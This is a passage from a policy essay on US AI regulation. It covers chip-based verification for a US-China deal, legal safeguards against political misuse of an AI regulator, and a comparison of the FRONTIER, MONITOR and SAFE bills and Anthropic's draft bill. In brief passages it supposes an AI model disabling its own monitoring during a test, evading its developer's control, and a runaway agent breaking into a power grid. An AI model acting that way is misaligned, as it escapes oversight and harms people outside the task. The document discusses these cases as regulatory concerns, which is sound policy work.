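| Location checks | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner claims | Early products | Moderate |
| Records of training runs | Whether chips ran the declared program | Mostly research | High |
| Resident inspectors and interviews | Undeclared work and false records | Familiar from arms control | High |

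Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A cheater can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check depends on a secret key inside the chip, which an owner might extract.

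Showing what a chip is doing is much harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. This could reveal a forbidden run without giving inspectors the finished model. The method requires trustworthy chips, and nobody has shown that it works against a determined government at the scale of a frontier data center.

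Inspectors might instead limit the cables between groups of chips. Pretraining needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions needs much less communication between chips. But reinforcement learning, the stage of training that a perplexity ceiling misses, is also the hardest to detect from outside, because it consists largely of a model generating answers and can look a lot like serving customers.

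Both governments would have to accept a good deal of intrusion. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory, Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, and both checked large loads leaving the gates. AI inspectors would need to look inside the buildings, where they might learn commercial and military secrets. China is already suspicious of monitoring built into American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

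A shared ceiling on perplexity would require even more of each side, which would have to let the other, or a third party both trusted, run a secret test on its unreleased models. Counting chips and declaring the largest training runs would be a more realistic start.

Official talks haven't reached that stage. Along with the incident channel, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected a meeting by November. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), provide for an exchange of views but contain no limit on AI or right to inspect. On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary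 Scott Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue.

The incident channel could still prevent a serious mistake. If an American company's runaway agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take the intrusion for a military attack. A quick, honest call from Washington could stop the crisis from growing, but only if the company had noticed the agent and told its own government.

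## Legal safeguards against political misuse of a regulator

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel admits that he can't design an AI regulator that a power-hungry government wouldn't want to exploit. Probably nobody can, but lawmakers can still make a regulator hard to exploit. *Liberty by Design* suggests a way to test their design. Its author, the programmer Fisher (2025), argues that we should assume voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and build a government that would survive it. For an AI regulator, lawmakers would imagine an official who wants to punish a developer because its chatbot criticizes the president. The official should need the help of people he can't fire to do this, and the safeguards should delay an honest regulator as little as possible.

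### A closed list of measurable risks

Congress could let the regulator act only on a short list of dangers, each defined by a measurement. For biological weapons, the rule could cover a model if novices who use it complete certain planning tasks much more often than novices who use a search engine, with the margin set in the statute. This test would leave less room for interpretation than the phrase "helps make biological weapons," and a model's political opinions, such as its views on tariffs, wouldn't affect the result.

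By contrast, the FTC's authority over "unfair or deceptive" practices rests on what Chief Justice John Roberts called a "startlingly abstract idea" in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

A closed list fails when a danger appears that isn't on it. Loss of control is already hard to list, because testers have no agreed way to measure it. Congress could name particular acts instead, such as a model disabling its own monitoring during a test, but a model might get out of control in some other way.

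Amending the statute for each new danger could take years. American drug law offers a compromise in which the attorney general can put a new drug under temporary federal control for two years while the usual procedure continues. Congress could let an AI regulator add a danger to the list for six months and require a new law to keep it there. To limit abuse during those months, the regulator could be allowed to require tests and disclosure but not to block a model. Even an honest regulator would then be unable to stop a model that posed the new danger until Congress acted.

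### A ban on judging opinions

The statute could also forbid the regulator from treating a model's output on politics, religion or public officials as evidence of danger. That ban would have to cover the regulator's test questions, because a secret set of questions can hide a political test, as the Chinese system shows. A judge or an inspector working for Congress could review the questions without publishing them. Each review might take a few weeks, but it would be needed only when the test changed, so it wouldn't delay individual releases.

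To avoid the loophole in the 1927 radio law, the ban should also name punishments that come after the speech, including fines, slow reviews and the loss of a permit. However, the ban would leave a gap in safety, because a model that is unusually good at manipulating voters could be dangerous, and a regulator could hardly measure that ability without judging political speech.

The First Amendment already provides some protection. Several American states once required cinemas to submit films to a censorship board. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and prove that the law doesn't protect it. The censor may hold the film back only briefly before then, and the court must decide promptly.

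Pre-release approval for AI resembles film licensing, but courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A regulator that blocks a model for building cyberattacks can argue that it is regulating conduct, but that argument would be much weaker if it blocked the model for the opinions in its output. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by writing the *Freedman* protections into the AI statute.

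Officials can also suppress speech without issuing an order. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association sued Maria Vullo, who had run New York's financial regulator. It alleged that she had offered to overlook unrelated violations at Lloyd's, the insurance market, if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would violate the First Amendment if true, because officials may not coerce a private company to punish or suppress someone's views. The Court considered what Vullo said, what power she had over the insurers, whether they took her words as a threat and whether she mentioned consequences. Under the same test, an AI regulator would probably violate the First Amendment by hinting that a company's review would go faster if its chatbot spoke more favorably of the president.

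Such coercion is hard to prove. Less than a month after *Vullo*, the Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal pressure on social media companies, because they couldn't show that officials had caused the companies to remove their posts. Vullo herself escaped damages in 2025, when an appeals court ruled that the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Congress could require officials to record every contact with a developer about what its model says, and to publish the record within 30 days. Recording a call would take a few minutes. A dishonest official might leave calls out, but the company's own notes would then be evidence of a second violation.

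### The government's burden in court

Anthropic's framework would make the government go to court to block a model's release, so the company wouldn't have to sue to release it. American merger law works much the same way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can prolong the wait by demanding documents, but they generally need a court order to stop companies that are determined to merge.

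Congress would also have to decide what the government must prove. In most civil cases, a party must show that its claim is more likely true than not. That standard would work badly for predicting a catastrophe, since a model with a 5 percent chance of helping to start a pandemic would stay on sale. A better rule would make the government prove a fact, such as the model's score on the test in the statute, and let Congress decide in advance which score justifies blocking the model. Congress could then set a demanding standard of proof without requiring the government to show that disaster was likely.

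Judges may still defer too much when officials invoke national security, as the D.C. Circuit arguably did in Anthropic's case. The statute could require them to decide the facts for themselves and let lawyers with security clearances challenge classified evidence.

Requiring a court hearing need not leave the public exposed for months, because federal judges can already issue a temporary order without hearing the other side. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days, and a regulator could use it to hold a model back while the judge prepared a hearing. For open-weight models, the order would have to come before release, because nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them.

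Officials could still avoid the court by using an older law. In October, Londoño (2026) warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that few clear limits apply to the government's power to punish AI companies. Congress could make the new procedure the only way to block a model on safety grounds, even under export law. It tried something similar in 1978, when it made a new surveillance law one of the exclusive legal routes for domestic wiretapping. After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration secretly wiretapped without the warrants that law required, and the public learned of it only in 2005. Such a clause would have given Anthropic a strong case against the June directive, but it can't stop a program that officials keep secret.

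### Reasons and deadlines

When officials have to publish their reasons, a court can check whether those reasons are true. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed he had wanted the question long before anyone offered that reason. The Supreme Court rejected his explanation as contrived in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), and the administration dropped the question.

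That took about 15 months, long enough for several generations of AI models. The regulator could make a bad reason easier to spot by publishing how comparable models scored. If a critic's model and a supporter's model had the same score and the regulator blocked only the critic's, outsiders would see it the same day. But officials would have to keep some technical details secret, and they could use that secrecy to hide a weak case.

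Deadlines protect a company from an official who does nothing. The developer could release its model if the regulator hadn't gone to court within 30 days of receiving the test results. Officials might try to delay the deadline by demanding more documents, so the law should allow only one extension. An honest but overworked regulator could also miss the deadline on a dangerous model, or rush its review. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed their analysis. Fees from developers could pay for more staff and reduce this risk.

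### The president's power to fire commissioners

For most of the past century, Congress protected regulators from the president by limiting his power to fire them. The FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of these grounds and said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

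Slaughter sued, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the limit on firing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. Roberts argued that voters then know whom to blame when an agency uses its power badly.

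The Court treated three powers as executive: writing binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency, and suing in federal court. An AI regulator that could seek to block a model would have at least one of them. A president could therefore fire its head for refusing to target a critic, and a fixed term would offer no legal protection.

Some independence remains possible:

- **Bodies that investigate and inform:** the Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. It distinguished investigative and informative powers from the power to sue.
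- **The Federal Reserve:** the Court set the central bank apart because of its unusual history. On the same day it ruled by five votes to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office during her lawsuit, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as a narrow one, based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. A new AI agency could hardly claim a comparable history.
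- **Specialized courts:** the Court left open whether Congress can protect judges on bodies such as the Tax Court.
- **Lower-ranking officials:** the Court didn't say whether the president can directly fire people whom agency heads appoint, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service also lists ways Congress can still restrain an agency whose members the president can fire. Congress can require Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority of votes. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, the president's party holds three, and the statute requires four votes to seek a block. The president's allies then need at least one vote from the other party. If he fires both members from the other party, only three members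 remain, too few to seek a block.

This rule stops a president from using the commission against his critics, but it also lets a president who dislikes regulation shut the commission down by firing two people. Even if no one is fired, two members could block action against a dangerous model. A president might also look for loyalists who nominally belong to the other party, and the Senate would have to refuse to confirm them.

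### Separating tests, decisions and enforcement

If one office tests a model, decides what the result means and punishes the developer, a single dishonest appointee can abuse all three powers. The United States divides this work in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but only the FAA can ground an airplane. After *Slaughter*, dividing an AI regulator into three executive agencies would protect companies less, because the president could probably fire the heads of all three. Dividing the work among the branches of government would protect them better.

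Congress could have its own staff test the models and publish the results. It already has an investigative body, the Government Accountability Office, and the president cannot fire its head, who serves a 15-year term. An executive agency would then decide whether to ask a court to block a model, and a judge would decide whether to grant the request. A president who wanted to punish a critic would control only the request. The testing body's legality would be less certain if it could force companies to hand over their models than if it studied models they had provided voluntarily.

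This arrangement is much better at stopping a false accusation than at stopping favoritism. The president could order the agency not to sue a friendly company whose model had failed. The published result would embarrass him, but it wouldn't take the model off the market. The testers might also come under pressure from the party that controls Congress. Roberts similarly said in *Slaughter* that agencies protected from the president often become more subservient to Congress. Handing each case from one body to another might also cause a delay of a week or two.

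### An example with 40 models

Suppose a regulator tests 40 models a year and 2 of them are dangerous. Its test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. On average, it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones each year, so about two-thirds of its flags are false. If an official can decide alone what to do about a flag, he can use it to bargain with the developer or threaten it. He could clear a safe model in return for a favor, and nobody could tell from the test result that he had done anything wrong.

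Now suppose a separate team gives each flagged model a second, equally accurate test, and the regulator can go to court only if the model fails both. Suppose also that judges uphold 95 percent of correct blocks and reject 80 percent of wrong ones.

| Procedure | Dangerous models blocked per year | Safe models blocked per year | Share of blocks that are wrong | Dangerous models released per year |
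|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.8 | 3.8 | 68% | 0.2 |
| Two tests | 1.62 | 0.38 | 19% | 0.38 |
| Two tests and a hearing | 1.54 | 0.08 | 5% | 0.46 |

With both safeguards, the regulator would wrongly block a safe model about once every 13 years instead of almost four times a year, but a dangerous model would get through about every two years instead of every five. Congress could add a third test to decide cases where the first two disagreed. Before the hearing, this would cut missed dangerous models from 0.38 a year to 0.22, but raise the number of safe models that failed from 0.38 a year to 0.72.

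If the second test takes three weeks and the hearing another four, a safe model that fails both tests waits seven weeks. Most safe models don't wait at all, and the average delay across all 38 is about two and a half days.

The safeguards also help against a dishonest official. Suppose he rigs the first test so that a critic's safe model always fails. The model has a 10 percent chance of failing the second test, and if it does, the company has a 20 percent chance of losing in court, so his plan succeeds 2 percent of the time. He can still delay the company by three weeks, which may let a competitor release first. A company that wins should therefore recover its losses from the government, and the law should limit how often the regulator can retest the same model.

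These figures hold only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If half of the first test's false flags came from a flaw that the second test shared, about 2.1 safe models a year would fail both, instead of 0.38. The second team therefore needs its own questions and methods, and should preferably work for an employer the official doesn't control.

### Private evaluators

Private organizations could supply that second team. The government would accredit several of them, and a developer would need a report from one. An official who wanted a false result would have to corrupt a firm that didn't work for him, and other firms could check its work. Supporters also expect private evaluators to keep up with the technology. Lori Trahan's office collected endorsements for a House bill in *What They're Saying*. In it, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI,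 calls for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

Competition can also make evaluators too lenient, because a developer can take its business elsewhere after a bad report. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The commission that investigated the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

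An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists changed this for a random group of factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecking some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Rechecking works best when there is a clear right answer, so it is harder to apply to AI than to pollution. But a regulator could plant a known flaw in a test model and see which evaluators found it.

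To keep officials from expelling an evaluator that clears a critic's model, the law could require them to publish the requirements for evaluators, accept any organization that meets them, and get a court order before removing an evaluator. Removing an incompetent evaluator would then also take longer. Assigning evaluators at random needn't slow releases if there are enough qualified ones, but there may not be in the early years.

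### Expiry dates

Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in *Slaughter* that Congress may find it hard to take power back from an agency. The president would probably veto the attempt, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. If the power to block models expired after three years, however, a president who wanted to keep it would need Congress to pass a new law.

In Patel's own example, the bulk collection of phone records, an expiry date helped, but only after a leak. The government used a Patriot Act provision that Congress extended several times while many members knew little about the program. Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. When the provision was about to expire in 2015, Congress had to decide whether to renew it, and ended the bulk collection. An AI law should therefore require a public account of every block before each renewal vote.

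The regulator's powers should expire, but a developer's permission to sell a model should not, because a president could use the renewal to threaten the developer. Presidents did this to broadcasters, who had to renew their licenses every few years.

An expiry date doesn't slow individual decisions. Its main drawback is that a deadlocked Congress could let a useful power lapse just as models became more dangerous. Congress could reduce that risk by making the disclosure duties permanent and putting an expiry date only on the power to block.

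### State laws as a second authority

A president can fire the head of a federal agency but not California's attorney general. If federal regulators ignored a dangerous model from a politically friendly company, a state with its own law could still investigate. State law therefore helps against favoritism, which the other safeguards do little to prevent. It doesn't help much when federal regulators are too harsh, because a state can't put a model back on sale after a federal court has blocked it.

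State officials can abuse their power too, as Missouri's attorney general did when he threatened AI companies over a ranking of presidents. Any of the fifty state attorneys general could do the same, and some may be tempted to because they want to run for higher office. A federal law could forbid states to punish companies for opinions in their models' output, while leaving states free to set stricter safety rules.

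This would take companies time and money, since they might have to prepare different reports for different states. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls such a patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating and wants one federal law to replace it. A single audit that every state accepted would remove much of the duplication. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, concludes that the bill Anthropic drafted was not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden.

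### Limits on the government's own use of AI

Most of these safeguards depend on people who might refuse an improper order or, as Fisher adds, tell the public about it. If an AI regulator used software that follows any order to choose its targets and write its complaints, very few people would need to go along with an abuse.

Amodei has proposed bans on particular government uses, such as analyzing data bought in bulk for surveillance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests a broader procedure. Congress would list high-risk areas of government and forbid the use of AI in them by default. Before using AI in one of them, the president would need Congress to approve a detailed proposal describing the system, its safeguards and the permitted and forbidden uses.

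Normally, opponents of a president's program need enough votes to pass a law against it and override his veto. Under this proposal, they could stop the program by withholding approval. If Congress put the investigation of AI companies on the list, it could insist that a named official personally approve each case.

The president might describe a program so that it seemed to fall outside the list, and the public might never learn of a secret program. Congress could reduce these risks by giving its own investigators access to records of what government AI systems do. Fisher would also give Congress and the courts their own AI, because people alone couldn't read all those records.

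Approval could take months, and the government might lose useful tools, including some that would help it respond to a cyberattack. An exception for emergencies would solve that problem, but presidents tend to declare emergencies too readily, so the exception should end after a few weeks unless Congress extends it.

### A government that ignores the courts

Every safeguard described so far depends on officials obeying the law, or at least the courts. A despot might obey neither. He could order the regulator he had inherited to block a critic's model, ignore the court's ruling and threaten anyone who resisted. The safeguards would then fail when people most needed them, but the regulator would remain in place.

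American officials don't always comply with court rulings even now. In July 2025 the Washington Post examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the Trump administration, and found that officials were accused of defying or evading the ruling in about a third. A president also has more ways to hurt an AI company than any AI statute could cover. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel mentions permits for the power plants that data centers need, antitrust enforcement, and federal contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic's chips and funding.

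Supporters of regulation can reply that safeguards make abuse more difficult and more visible. An official who could otherwise punish a company by ignoring its application would have to falsify a test, explain away a second one and openly disobey a judge. He would need help from more people, any of whom could refuse or talk to a reporter. Investors, voters and members of his own party can also tell the difference between a disputed safety decision and open defiance of a court.

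Many governments that abuse power still prefer to look lawful. During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June 1952, and he returned the mills at once, although he thought the decision was wrong. Legal safeguards are most useful against a government that obeys the courts, even if it pushes the law as far as judges allow. They are much weaker against a president who controls the police and no longer cares what judges say, but such a president could send the police to an AI company's office even if Congress had never created a regulator.

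A leader who wanted to misuse a regulator could still do so more easily if it had certain tools. If the regulator kept copies of every frontier model, the leader could take them. If it had a switch that could shut down any data center, the leader could use it against opponents, and no court order would physically prevent that. Congress should therefore never give the regulator such tools. Evaluators can test models on the developer's computers without keeping a copy, and the company's own staff can carry out a shutdown order. In an emergency, an honest regulator would lose important minutes because it would have to call the company and rely on someone there to act.

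## The current US bills tested against misuse

Four proposals circulating in Congress would let the federal government stop a frontier model. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Three House members have a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own. None is law, and this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

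*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the three congressional bills have a similar structure. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up tests for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version of the **FRONTIER Act** in July with four colleagues from both parties. Obernolte's office promoted it as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have overridden state laws on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to BillTrack50. Trahan's November revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte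 has not formally joined it, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary must put this finding in writing. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal requires a new finding. The company gets a quick hearing at which the government carries the burden of proof. The largest developers must also hire a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the government within 72 hours.

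Schiff's **MONITOR** bill would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

**SAFE** is a draft bill by Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders.

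Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or "the model evading its developer's controls", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order blocking the model.

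The table gives FRONTIER's July wording, except that the last row reflects the November revision.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce regulator | Secretary of Commerce | Federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | The model lacks approval | The model fails federal standards or poses an immediate danger | Imminent risk from one of three causes |
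| Who tests | Licensed independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the company | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Stronger state safety laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Mostly overridden |

John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been leading Senate talks on another bill, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In September, aides said the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the federal government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the tests or how much power the government should have.

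### A model that criticizes tariffs

An official would have great difficulty using FRONTIER's emergency power to block a model for calling the president's tariffs a mistake. The July text defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The official might claim that the model's criticism could crash the stock market, but the bill excludes "the loss of value of equity" from property damage.

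He could do more by targeting the evaluator. An under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce licenses the verification organizations. The under secretary must revoke an organization's license if models it verified fail to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", unless the organization had flagged the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

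Applying that standard requires knowing the probability of a disaster, which nobody knows. If a model has expected benefits of $50 billion a year and a 1 percent annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, its expected loss is $10 billion a year and it passes. At 6 percent, the expected loss rises to $60 billion and the model fails. A hostile official could choose the higher figure and remove an evaluator that had cleared the critic's model.

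Anthropic's draft offers better protection. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, political opinions are not among the draft's three causes, and a judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department. Evaluators also certify themselves, so the official has no license to revoke.

Under SAFE, the official could try to write a political test into the federal standards, perhaps as a limit on misleading answers about the economy. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it, so developers would probably know about the test in advance. An emergency order would be faster. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes that power as "targeted" and meant for "a serious and immediate danger",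 which tariff criticism plainly isn't. The strength of these limits would depend largely on whether the final text defines those words as closely as FRONTIER defines catastrophic risk.

MONITOR is the most exposed to this abuse, because the official can leave the developer's application unanswered. General administrative law lets a company sue over an unreasonable delay, but the lawsuit could easily take longer than the model stays at the frontier. The official would lose most of this power if the law treated a missed deadline as approval.

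### A developer that refuses surveillance work

Suppose an official wants to punish a developer for refusing to let the government use its model for domestic surveillance. FRONTIER's grounds for an emergency order do not include a refusal to sell.

The July text would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. A company could cite this clause against another directive like the one that took Fable and Mythos off the market. But the stated reason for that directive was possible use by foreign military intelligence, which an official could call a national security concern separate from catastrophic risk. The clause would probably not stop a supply chain designation like Hegseth's, because the Pentagon presents that as a decision about what the military buys.

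An approval system gives officials much more leverage than Hegseth had over Anthropic. Under MONITOR, an official could hint that a company's next model won't be approved until the company drops its contract terms, which would threaten its sales to every customer. Such a threat would probably be unconstitutional under *NRA v. Vullo*, but the company would have to prove that the official made it. SAFE creates a similar opening for misuse inside the company, because evaluators could delay the developer's research as well as its sales by deliberately working slowly.

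Under Anthropic's draft, developers would not need permission to release a model, so the official would have little to bargain with. Congress could add some protection to any of these texts by forbidding officials to consider whether, or on what terms, a developer sells to the government. The SAFE sponsors promise "due process", but their announcement doesn't mention such a rule.

### A model that refuses unlawful orders

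FRONTIER's July definition of catastrophic risk covers a model "evading control of such developer or a user of such model". A government agency that uses the model is a user, so if the model refused an order to prepare charges against the president's opponents, an official could describe the refusal as evading the agency's control.

He would still have to connect the refusal to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which seems impossible for a political prosecution. That connection would be easier to make in a war. If a model refused to select targets because it judged the order unlawful, officials could predict that more than 50 soldiers would die as a result.

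The reporting rules have a lower threshold. "Loss of control of such model" counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and the July definitions don't explain the phrase. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty for violating the transparency and reporting rules as $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who opt in can enforce those rules too. If a developer treated the refusal as normal behavior, and an attorney general decided 90 days after the reporting deadline that it had been a loss of control, the attorney general could seek up to $90 million. A state official who wanted to punish a developer would find these penalties much more useful than the federal emergency power.

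Anthropic's draft handles this case better because it refers only to the developer's controls. If a developer trains its model to refuse unlawful orders, a refusal shows that the training worked. The drawback of leaving users out is that a power company might lose control of an AI agent while the agent's developer insisted that nothing had evaded the developer's controls. Congress could instead keep users in the definition and exempt open refusals.

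SAFE would let CAISI, the federal testing body, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues treat this mainly as a power over automated AI research. Unless the final bill limits it to such research, an official could argue that a model that can refuse people's instructions is not under meaningful human oversight. If approval under MONITOR depends on tests for loss of control, a developer might have to train such refusals out of its model before selling it.

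### A model that can help make a pathogen

A good safeguard must also let officials act when the danger is real, for example when a sound test shows that a model helps novices make a dangerous pathogen.

MONITOR and SAFE work best here. Under MONITOR, the developer could not release the model without approval, so the government would not lose time going to court. SAFE's tests would come even before the developer's own staff began using the model.

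FRONTIER would probably also let the government act, because the July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present even when no attack is near, so a model on sale that could help a terrorist seems to qualify even if nobody has identified a particular terrorist.

The bill covers a model's help only if it is "not publicly available", and it excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere. A developer's lawyers could use both provisions, since much of the relevant biology is in textbooks and journals. A model may be dangerous mainly because it picks out the right facts and explains why an experiment failed, and a court might or might not regard that as public information. The bill rightly prevents a developer from defending its model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same instructions,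 because the other source can't be a "foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model.

FRONTIER also depends on someone reporting danger. Only about five companies are large enough to need a licensed evaluator, and the secretary doesn't have to act on a referral. A politically friendly company could therefore keep a dangerous model on sale, at least until a state intervened.

Anthropic's draft makes this case the hardest. An evaluator would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to build its own detailed case, and the judge would not have to defer to the evaluator either. If judges took "imminent" to mean that an attack was close, a failed test would not be enough, because an attacker might need months to make the pathogen. The model could stay on sale throughout, unless the judge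 issued a temporary order.

### Which races the texts would slow

FRONTIER mainly addresses the problem that developers don't know how careful their rivals are. Developers would publish safety frameworks and a report on each new model. But incident reports go to the government, so competitors would learn from them only if officials published enough. The July text also lets each organization propose its own tests and methods, so evaluators' reports would be difficult to compare, and a clean report from one might mean much less than a clean report from another.

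The July text also limits its coverage to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the under secretary may raise but not lower. As training methods improve, models as capable as those covered today will fall below it, and officials will be unable to bring them back under the bill.

MONITOR would remove the advantage of rushing a model to market without proper tests. It would do less about a company that kept its best model for its own research. SAFE addresses that kind of competition by requiring tests before internal use.

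SAFE would also let CAISI require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on what goes into development. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with pacing and note that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

This would solve a prisoner's dilemma only if every leading developer had a comparable limit. Under the quoted wording, companies specify the bounds themselves. If CAISI accepted different bounds from different companies, a cautious developer could still lose its market to a less cautious one, and an official could give a favored company a looser limit. A common formula for the bounds would solve both problems among American developers.

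Much of SAFE's weakness comes from its 18-month delay. At the pace Mozilla estimated, the length of tasks that closed models can complete would grow almost tenfold in that time. A rule that then allowed this length to double only once a year would start from the higher level. The delay would also give developers a reason to race before growth became harder. The Secretary of Commerce would have emergency powers almost immediately, but an emergency order is a poor substitute for a steady limit on everyone.

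Congress could start measuring sooner through a separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says it would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop their successors. Federal evaluators could ask developers how much of this work they complete without human review. Under the bill, the government would also support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The bill might give CAISI some of the data it would need to set SAFE's limits.

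Anthropic's draft does less for coordination than its detailed rules suggest. Hashim praises its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects the draft's self-certified evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Developers would have little reason to trust such an evaluator's report on a rival.

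### How hard it should be to block a model

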